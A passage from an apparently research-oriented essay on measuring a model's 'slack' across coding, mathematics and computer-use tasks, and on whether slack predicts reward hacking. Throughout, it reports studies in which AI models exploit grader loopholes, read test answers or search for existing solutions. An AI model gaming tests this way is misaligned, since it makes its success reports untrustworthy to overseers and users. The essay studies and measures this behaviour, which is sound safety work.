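Using a single ability number for each model also makes the gap in slack between a coding task and a mathematics problem the same for every model, because ability cancels and leaves only the difference in difficulty. A researcher therefore couldn't use that number to test whether Claude models cheat more in coding because they have more slack there than other models with the same overall ability.

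Fitting a separate ability for each domain solves this problem, but the two scales again have unrelated zero points, so the researcher can no longer say whether a coding task is harder than a mathematics problem. The researcher can still calculate a model's slack in each domain. This approach also requires enough results from each model in both domains.

### Time horizons in other domains

Human time seems to avoid these problems, since an hour is the same length in every domain. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested how well the measure carries over between domains by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, competition mathematics and science questions, but their horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model therefore had 5.3 to 6.6 doublings less slack on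 a computer-use task than on a software task that takes a human the same time.

These figures are now old, and horizons in most of the domains were doubling every two to six months, so the study is more useful for comparing domains than for estimating current horizons. The gaps between domains may have changed too, since some were improving faster than others.

Many of the human times were also rough estimates. For the MATH benchmark, one of the authors, Thomas Kwa, timed himself on practice questions until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels. For AIME-style problems, he estimated how a contestant should divide the three hours among 15 questions, assuming the longest would take five times as long as the shortest. For competitive programming, he used his typical times from preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard.

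METR also adjusted the mathematics times for failure, which it didn't do for its own software tasks. The adjusted time is the expected total if people keep trying a problem until one of them solves it. Under Kwa's assumptions, the last AIME question would take about 24 minutes, but he estimated that a good contestant would solve it only 10% of the time. This raises the adjusted time to about four hours. The adjustment alone removes 3.3 doublings of slack on that question, but it hardly changes the time for the first question.

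Some benchmarks showed almost no relationship between length and success. In video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, so METR left video out of its main comparison. Counting only the part of a video needed to answer the question didn't make the relationship stronger. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length.

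METR used the length of the video in place of the time a person needs, so this result doesn't show that human time fails for video. Someone who can skip through an hour-long video may find the answer in a few minutes. The result does show that a quantity measured in minutes doesn't necessarily measure difficulty. Price wasn't a good substitute on freelance programming jobs either, since it didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do a job.

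### The same slack can mean different odds

The chance of success at a given slack depends on the slope β. In METR's July 2025 study, the average slope on software tasks was about 0.6 logits per doubling, so two doublings of slack add 1.2 logits, which gives a 77% chance of success. With a slope of 0.25, they add 0.5 logits, which gives 62%. To reach 77% with the lower slope, a model would need 4.8 doublings of slack, or a task about 28 times shorter than its horizon.

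If more than half the models on a benchmark had a slope below 0.25, METR considered the relationship between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. Slopes also differed between models on the same benchmark. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, success depended strongly on human time for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Errors in the human times can also change the slope. Competitive programming had a much steeper slope than METR's own tasks. For the slopes to match, hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the five times Kwa assumed. METR considers a ratio of 40 unlikely, but a smaller error in the assumed times could still explain part of the difference. A shallow slope could mean that task length matters little to an agent, or just that the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks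 of the same length.

METR had only overall scores for computer use, so it couldn't estimate the slope and assumed 0.6. This assumption matters a lot when a model's score is far from 50%. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and a model solves 80% of them. The model's estimated horizon is 10 minutes with a slope of 0.6, but 93 minutes with a slope of 0.25. The gap of 40 to 100 times between computer use and other domains is therefore quite uncertain.

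### Newer results in mathematics

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) provides better data for mathematics. Project Euler is a website of problems that require mathematical insight and programming, and it records how soon after publication each person solves a problem. Holmes and Schmitt compared the times of the five fastest people with 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 recent problems. The 50% horizon was 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

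The slope for Opus 4.6 was much steeper on Project Euler than on METR's software tasks. Its 80% horizon there was 1.27 hours, which implies a slope of 0.98 logits per doubling, compared with 0.41 on METR's tasks. Two doublings of slack therefore correspond to an 88% chance of success on Project Euler and about 70% on METR's tasks. These figures are imprecise because only three or four of the Project Euler problems took people longer than the strongest models' horizons.

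The horizons also depend heavily on whose times are used. When Holmes and Schmitt used the 50 fastest solvers instead of the single fastest, GPT-5.4's horizon rose from 2.7 to 107 hours. The clock starts when a problem is published, so much of this increase probably comes from people who started hours or days later.

Slack is more stable than this, because slower solvers lengthen both the horizon and the measured time per problem. In the table, slack on a typical problem is each horizon divided by the average human time from the same group of solvers.

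| Human times taken from | Typical problem | GPT-5.4 horizon | GPT-5.4 slack, in doublings | Opus 4.6 horizon | Opus 4.6 slack, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest solver | 0.26 hours | 2.7 hours | 3.4 | 2.7 hours | 3.4 |
| Fastest 5 | 0.43 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.3 | 3.4 hours | 3.0 |
| Fastest 50 | 3.25 hours | 107 hours | 5.0 | 37.5 hours | 3.5 |

From the first row to the last, GPT-5.4's horizon grows by 5.3 doublings but its slack by only 1.7. For Opus 4.6, the horizon grows by 3.8 doublings and the slack hardly changes. Comparing mathematics with coding can therefore be reasonable even if they use different kinds of human baseline, as long as each task's time and its domain's horizon use the same one. Combining a horizon based on the 50 fastest solvers with a time from the single fastest would add several doublings of false slack.

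Holmes and Schmitt also compared human time with the number of tokens a model generates per correct answer, counting the tokens from failed attempts. For GPT-5.4, a problem that took people ten times as long needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens. Two doublings of human time therefore correspond to about 1.3 doublings of tokens, so slack measured in human time isn't interchangeable with slack measured in tokens. The comparison covers only problems that the model solved at least half the time, and the relationship could differ on harder ones.

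### Newer results in computer use

AI agents have become much better at computer use since METR's 2025 study. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark take people about two minutes, and leading agents now complete roughly 80% of them. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a median of 1.6 hours and involve office software, email, banking sites and other applications. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them.

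GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take longer than 163 minutes. The two benchmarks together suggest a 50% horizon between 2 and 45 minutes. Opus 4.6, an older model, has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, which is at least 16 times as long. The comparison is crude because the newer tasks are harder in ways other than length and require an agent to get every part right.

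Human time predicted difficulty for agents especially poorly on tasks that people find quick. *OSWorld 2.0* classified tasks by agents' average partial scores and found that only 11% of those that take people under 30 minutes were easy for agents, while 44% were hard. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent works from occasional screenshots, and the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. Agents used more steps on tasks with longer human times, so human time was a better predictor of how much work agents would do than of whether they would succeed.

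### A worked example with three tasks

The figures in this example are invented. A model has been trained on a coding task, a mathematics problem and a computer-use task, each of which takes a skilled person 30 minutes.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50% horizon in that domain | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 2 minutes |
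| Slope, in logits per doubling | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Success rate after training | 77% | 88% | 9% |
| Base solve rate | 1/64 | 1/4 | under 1/1,000 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 20 nats | 8 nats | 12 nats |
| Solution length, in tokens | 40,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Token budget | 160,000 | 32,000 | 320,000 |

The success rates after training follow from the horizons and slopes. Slack on each scale is then:

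| Scale | Coding | Mathematics | Computer use | Most slack to least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory, in logits | 1.2 | 2.0 | −2.3 | mathematics, coding, computer use |
| Human time, in doublings | 2.0 | 2.0 | −3.9 | coding and mathematics tied, computer use |
| Base solve rate, in nats | 17.3 | 7.1 | at most 11.7 | coding, computer use, mathematics |
| Solution length, log₂(B/L), in doublings | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | computer use, mathematics, coding |

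The coding task and the mathematics problem have equal slack on the human-time scale because their horizons are the same, but the mathematics problem has more slack under item response theory because the model solves it more often.

When difficulty is measured by the base solve rate, computer use has more slack than mathematics, even though the model fails the computer-use task 91% of the time. This is because the formula subtracts only the divergence needed to reach the model's actual success rate. Going from 1/1,000 to 9% needs 0.3 nats, so almost all of the 12 nats count as slack. The simpler formula D + ln p, which assumes success every time, reverses the order of the two tasks, giving 15.8 nats for coding, 6.6 for mathematics and at most 5.1 for computer use. The computer-use figures are upper limits because the base solve rate could be far below 1/1,000.

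Differences in answer length also distort comparisons in nats. An average shift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 40,000-token coding solution but 4 nats over a 4,000-token mathematics solution. The coding task would therefore appear to have far more surplus optimization, even though training had changed the model's writing by the same amount per token in both domains.

Measured by solution length, the computer-use task has the most slack because its budget is the largest relative to its length. Measured by the remainder B − L, computer use still ranks first, with 300,000 spare tokens, but coding now ranks second, with 120,000, and mathematics last, with 28,000.

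A standardized scale would hide all these differences. If each task were of average difficulty for its benchmark, all three would have a standardized difficulty of 0, and using a single ability number for the model would give the same slack on each.

The choice of scale could thus change how a researcher interprets an experiment. Suppose the model cheated most on the computer-use task. A researcher using human time would conclude that cheating was most common where slack was lowest, while one using solution length would conclude that it was most common where slack was highest. The safest comparison in this example is between coding and computer use, because coding has more slack on every scale except solution length. That scale ignores whether the model can do the task.

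## Does slack on any scale predict reward hacking?

In most experiments so far, a given model cheats more as its slack shrinks. Slack is much less useful for comparing different models, because two models that are equally good at the same tasks can cheat at very different rates. Cheating also depends on how difficult the exploit is, which slack doesn't measure.

### Making the honest task harder

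The most direct test is to make the honest task harder while leaving the exploit available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) does this with multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job has a standard version and a hard version with the same shortcuts but more distractions, tighter limits on time and memory, extra hidden checks, and up to ten times as much data.

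All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Jobs completed | Cheating, standard | Cheating, hard | Odds of cheating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 2.2 |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% | 1.8 |
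| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% | 1.8 |

It is very unlikely that all 13 cheating rates rose by chance, although small increases such as Opus 4.5's aren't significant individually. Which model reacted most depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. o3's cheating rate rose by 7.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by only 3.3, but V3's odds of cheating grew almost sevenfold while o3's almost doubled.

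The median honest success took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. On the solution-length scale, log₂(B/L), the longer solutions alone remove 0.9 doublings of slack, and the tighter budgets remove more. Thaman changed the work and the budget together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the extra cheating.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, changed the budget and the task separately, though on simpler tasks. They planted loopholes in text-based games and used software to record each time a model used one. They made the word-guessing game Wordle harder by cutting the budget from six guesses to two. For two puzzles they changed the task itself, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Hack rates rose steadily over five levels of difficulty for most of the five models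 in most of the games.

Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs. If a model cheats in three runs out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the general trend is more reliable than any single result.

The scales would measure these changes differently. Going from three disks to seven lengthens the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127, or 4.2 doublings, but hardly changes the shortest program that solves the puzzle, because one short procedure works for any number of disks. Cutting the guesses in Wordle lowers the chance of success but probably wouldn't raise the human completion time, because METR averages only successful attempts and a person who wins within two guesses finishes quickly. A researcher using human time would therefore see cheating rise with no apparent loss of slack.

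The pattern also appears in realistic software work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 tasks from large open-source projects and looked for attempts to find an existing answer instead of working one out. Such attempts were rare on easy problems, and more models tended to make them on harder ones. The models usually began honestly and started looking for an existing answer once their own work stalled. The study used only 20 tasks, selected to be challenging, so it is weak evidence about tasks where models have a lot of slack.

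Failure during the attempt may be the immediate trigger for reward hacking. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that strengthens as a task goes badly, much like the desperation pattern that Anthropic found in Claude. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so a model can fail badly without cheating.

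In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks, hacking fell as the datasets grew, perhaps because more data makes an honest solution easier to find. On a task with no honest solution, judges classified only 16.3% of submissions as hacking, compared with 57.1% overall, which seems to conflict with that explanation. But agents often read the test answers on that task, and the judges counted this as hacking only if the submitted solution used them. Counting any reading of the answers as hacking could have reversed the result.

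### Equal slack and unequal cheating

In Thaman's results, o3 completed 87.9% of the jobs and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5%. If those were success rates on a single task, both models would have a slack of about 2.0 logits under the one-parameter model. But o3 cheated in 11.8% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in none. Across all 13 models, the correlation between completing jobs and cheating is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

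The completion rates include some runs in which the model cheated, so o3 may have less honest slack than its rate suggests, but this can't explain the difference. Even if every run in which o3 cheated passed and would otherwise have failed, o3 would still have completed 76.1% of the jobs honestly. That equals the total completion rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cheated in only 0.8% of its runs.

Training seems to affect reward hacking much more than slack does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, and they completed similar shares of the jobs. But R1-Zero, which DeepSeek then trained by reinforcement learning, cheated 23 times as often as V3, which was then trained mainly on examples. The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the rest of their later training also differed.

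Roth and colleagues' results show a similar spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58% of its games when it didn't cheat and GLM-5.1 won 57%, but their average hack rates were 9.5% and 25.9%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no conclusion about a general effect of model scale from such comparisons.

A study of slack should therefore compare each model with itself on different tasks. If it pools several models, it needs a separate baseline rate of cheating for each one. Otherwise, a few models with an unusual tendency to cheat could determine the result.

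### What the results mean for the two hypotheses

Hacking usually rose as slack fell in these experiments, which is evidence against the idea that spare capacity makes hacking more likely. But most of the exploits took little effort. In one of Thaman's log-searching tasks, an honest solution took about eight tool calls and a shortcut took two, so a model needed hardly any spare capacity to use the shortcut. Spare capacity could still matter for exploits that take a long time to find.

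*SpecBench* provides some evidence that slack predicts reward hacking. It measures hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rate on visible tests and its pass rate on hidden ones. Giving agents more rounds to improve the same program didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The extra rounds count as more slack when slack is measured by solution length, because the budget grows while the task stays the same.

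This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Wordle result, where a smaller budget led to more cheating. The effect of a budget may depend on whether the exploit uses it up. In Wordle, searching the computer's files didn't use up guesses, so the limit restricted only honest play. In *SpecBench*, the same rounds could go towards honest improvements or exploits.

*SpecBench* also compares hacking directly with solution length. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points, with an R² of 0.21. But the gap also includes honest mistakes. A longer program has more places for bugs, and if the hidden tests catch bugs that the visible ones miss, the gap widens without any cheating. The same problem weakens the finding that stronger models have smaller gaps.

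The opposing hypothesis is that training on hard tasks makes a model fixate on the score. Several experiments show that difficult training problems encourage hacking, at least in the training environment. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that 100% of unmonitored runs on the hard set led to hacking, compared with 60% on easier problems, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average.

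In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sorted mathematics problems by base solve rate. Their model initially solved 16.6% of the hard problems and 76.1% of the easy ones, and these average rates correspond to requirements of 1.8 and 0.3 nats. During training, a language model judged the answers and sometimes accepted worthless ones. Exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

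The training algorithm can produce this difference without any fixation on the score. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In a group of eight with q as the share of answers rewarded, a rewarded answer is reinforced in proportion to

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If an exploit is the only rewarded answer out of eight, its reinforcement is 2.5. If five honest answers are rewarded too, this falls to 0.5. The exploit is reinforced about 4.6 times as strongly when the honest attempts fail. Across Lyu and colleagues' actual runs, the ratio was about 2.6.

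None of this shows that hard training tasks leave models with a lasting disposition to cheat on other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models trained in a hackable environment also cheated on other coding benchmarks, so hacking can carry over. To test whether the difficulty of the training tasks matters, researchers would have to compare how much hacking carries over from hard tasks and from easy ones.

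The order of the training problems also matters. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs on coding problems and found that going from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. A better order for the same problems allowed almost twice as much training before hacking took over. A training set's average slack therefore can't predict when hacking will start.

### The difficulty of the exploit

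Thaman argues that hacking emerges when an exploit is simpler than the honest solution, given how the agent searches. One can express this as a gap:

gap = difficulty of the honest solution − difficulty of the exploit,

with both on the same scale. This isn't an established measure. If the same ability applies to both, it cancels, and the gap is the model's slack on the exploit minus its slack on the honest task.

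The best evidence that the gap matters comes from changing the exploit and leaving the honest task alone. When Thaman made the environments harder to exploit, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. Models completed 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before, so their slack on the honest tasks hardly changed.

Roth and colleagues found the same in Wordle, where hack rates fell steadily as they made a loophole harder to find over six levels. Two models cheated in every run at the easiest level, whose instructions told them where to look, and in none at the harder levels.

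The difficulty of an exploit also affects how quickly a model learns it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained a model on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. The model could copy the answer directly in some versions and needed one, two or three steps of arithmetic to recover it in others. With direct copying, the model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional step of arithmetic slowed learning, but the model eventually came close to the maximum in every version.

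A small gap may therefore only delay hacking in a long training run. But the loopholes in this experiment needed at most three steps of arithmetic, and a model might never find one during training that takes hours of skilled work.

The gap can also explain why a harder benchmark sometimes has less hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, models cheated less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems. The paper suggests that successful cheating was also harder on the LeetCode problems. If the exploit and the honest task become harder by the same amount, slack falls but the gap stays the same.

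Researchers can estimate the gap on several scales. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, reports that attempted exploits used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, a gap of 1.2 to 4.3 doublings on the solution-length scale. None of the attempts earned the reward, so these figures measure the tokens used to attempt an exploit and probably understate the tokens needed to succeed.

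Before training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced each worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. This product is in effect the exploit's base solve rate. In all 12 main runs where hacking took hold, the exploit with the highest product took hold first. The model almost never produced these answers naturally, so they had first fine-tuned it on examples, about a quarter of which were worthless answers.

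Their data also show that the gap is a limited predictor. Some exploits initially earned a reward in only about 0.75% of attempts, a requirement of 4.9 nats. The honest requirement on the hard problems was 1.8 nats, so these exploits took hold despite starting out 3.1 nats harder than honest work. This is probably because one exploit works on many problems, so each success reinforces the same habit, whereas solving one mathematics problem may help little with the next.

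Even so, the difficulty of the honest task mattered. On the easy problems, exploits that initially earned a reward in up to 3.7% of attempts (a requirement of 3.3 nats) never took hold. A useful prediction therefore needs the difficulty of the honest task, the difficulty of the exploit and a measure of how widely the exploit works.

A model's expectations may matter more than the exploit's actual difficulty. Gui had removed the answers from the test environment, but nearly all the models searched for them anyway. Gui's explanation is that they had learned to search in earlier training environments that leaked answers. If so, measuring the gap only in the current environment will miss part of the cause.

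### How exploits distort the measurement of slack

An exploit that nobody detects also makes a task look easier. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 attempts a task with an honest difficulty of 3 logits. It would succeed honestly 4.7% of the time. If it finds an exploit in 30% of its runs and works honestly in the rest, its recorded success rate is 33%.

| | Honest attempts only | Undetected exploits included |
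|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4.7% | 33% |
| Difficulty b, in logits | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Requirement −ln p, in nats | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The model appears to have 2.3 logits more slack than it really does. If other models find the same exploit, collecting more results won't correct the error.

Reward hacking is a common risk. *SWE-Marathon* cites a study that found that over 15% of tasks across five command-line benchmarks had graders that could be hacked. Roth and colleagues cite research that found hacking alone could achieve nearly perfect scores on some major benchmarks.

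Faulty tests cause the opposite error and also encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that nine of 154 coding problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem description. Some were almost impossible to pass honestly, and models cheated much more often on the faulty problems. Such tasks would have high fitted difficulty and frequent hacking, so they would strengthen the link between low slack and cheating even if the intended problem were easy. A study of slack should remove these tasks or analyse them separately.

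Even after detecting cheating, researchers have to decide how to score it. Suppose two models would each succeed honestly 80% of the time, but one cheats in a random fifth of its runs and always passes when it does. If the cheating runs count as failures, the cheating model's success rate is 64%, and it appears to have 0.8 logits less slack than the honest model. If they count as successes, its rate is 84%, and it appears to have 0.3 logits more. The scoring rule alone could therefore make cheating seem correlated with either low or high slack.

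### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways, and the last column of the table gives the resulting slack on an eight-hour task.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Slack, in doublings |
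|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.5 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.1 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | over 5 |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model's horizon.

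METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Under the standard method, new wording that reduced cheating could therefore raise the measured horizon without any change in the model's ability.

### Which scales resist exploits

Human completion time is the scale least affected by this distortion, provided that people were actually timed doing the tasks. The model's time horizon can still be distorted because it depends on the model's successes. METR searches runs for cheating automatically and by hand, and several people review the flagged runs, but an undetected exploit still raises the horizon.

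A model's horizon cancels out when researchers compare its slack on two tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol has three doublings less slack on a 16-hour task than on a two-hour task, whether its horizon is 11 hours or 270. Researchers can therefore test whether it cheats more on longer tasks without knowing its horizon. However, the difference doesn't show whether it has any slack on either task.

Attempted exploits in *SWE-Marathon* used less than half as many tokens as honest runs, so exploits can distort a difficulty scale based on token counts from models' own runs. Solution length resists this distortion if it comes from a reference solution that someone has checked.

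Cheating can distort item response theory and the base solve rate the most, since both depend entirely on recorded successes. Leaving a model's own results out of the fit removes the effect of its own cheating but not the effect of exploits that other models share. A better remedy is to estimate difficulty in a version of the task without the loophole, then measure cheating in a version that has it. This works well for planted loopholes like Roth and colleagues', but researchers can't remove a loophole they don't know about.

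### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared all four scales on the same hacking data. Thaman measured honest work in tool calls, Lyu and colleagues used base solve rates, and *SpecBench* used program length. Their results can't show which scale predicts hacking best, because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of hacking.

A proper comparison would start with coding, mathematics and computer-use tasks that have sound graders and no known loopholes. For each task, researchers would time several professionals, check a reference solution, run the base model hundreds of times and collect results from a varied group of other models. These measurements would give the task's requirement on each scale before any loophole could distort it.

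They would then add loopholes of varying difficulty to each task and record how often the trained models cheat. Making the honest task and the exploit harder independently would separate their effects. For each scale, researchers could fit

ln(odds of hacking) = m + αS + γE,

where m is the model's baseline tendency to cheat, S is its slack on the honest task and E is the difficulty of the exploit on the same scale. A positive α would support the view that spare capacity encourages hacking, and a negative α would mean that hacking rises as slack falls. Wang and Huang's conjecture that hacking worsens again beyond some threshold of capability would need a curved fit, with many tasks at the high-slack end.

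The best scale would be the one that most accurately predicts hacking on tasks left out of the fit. Researchers could test whether a scale works across domains by fitting the formula on coding and mathematics and using it to predict hacking in computer use. Ten runs per condition would be far too few, because reliably distinguishing a hack rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs in each.

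Testing the fixation hypothesis requires a separate training experiment. Researchers would train copies of one base model for the same number of steps, some on tasks with little slack and others on tasks with a lot, then compare how often they cheat on the same new tasks. Some copies in each group should train on tasks without loopholes. If, among these copies, those trained on hard tasks still cheated more, difficulty itself would be the likely cause, since they could not have practised an exploit.
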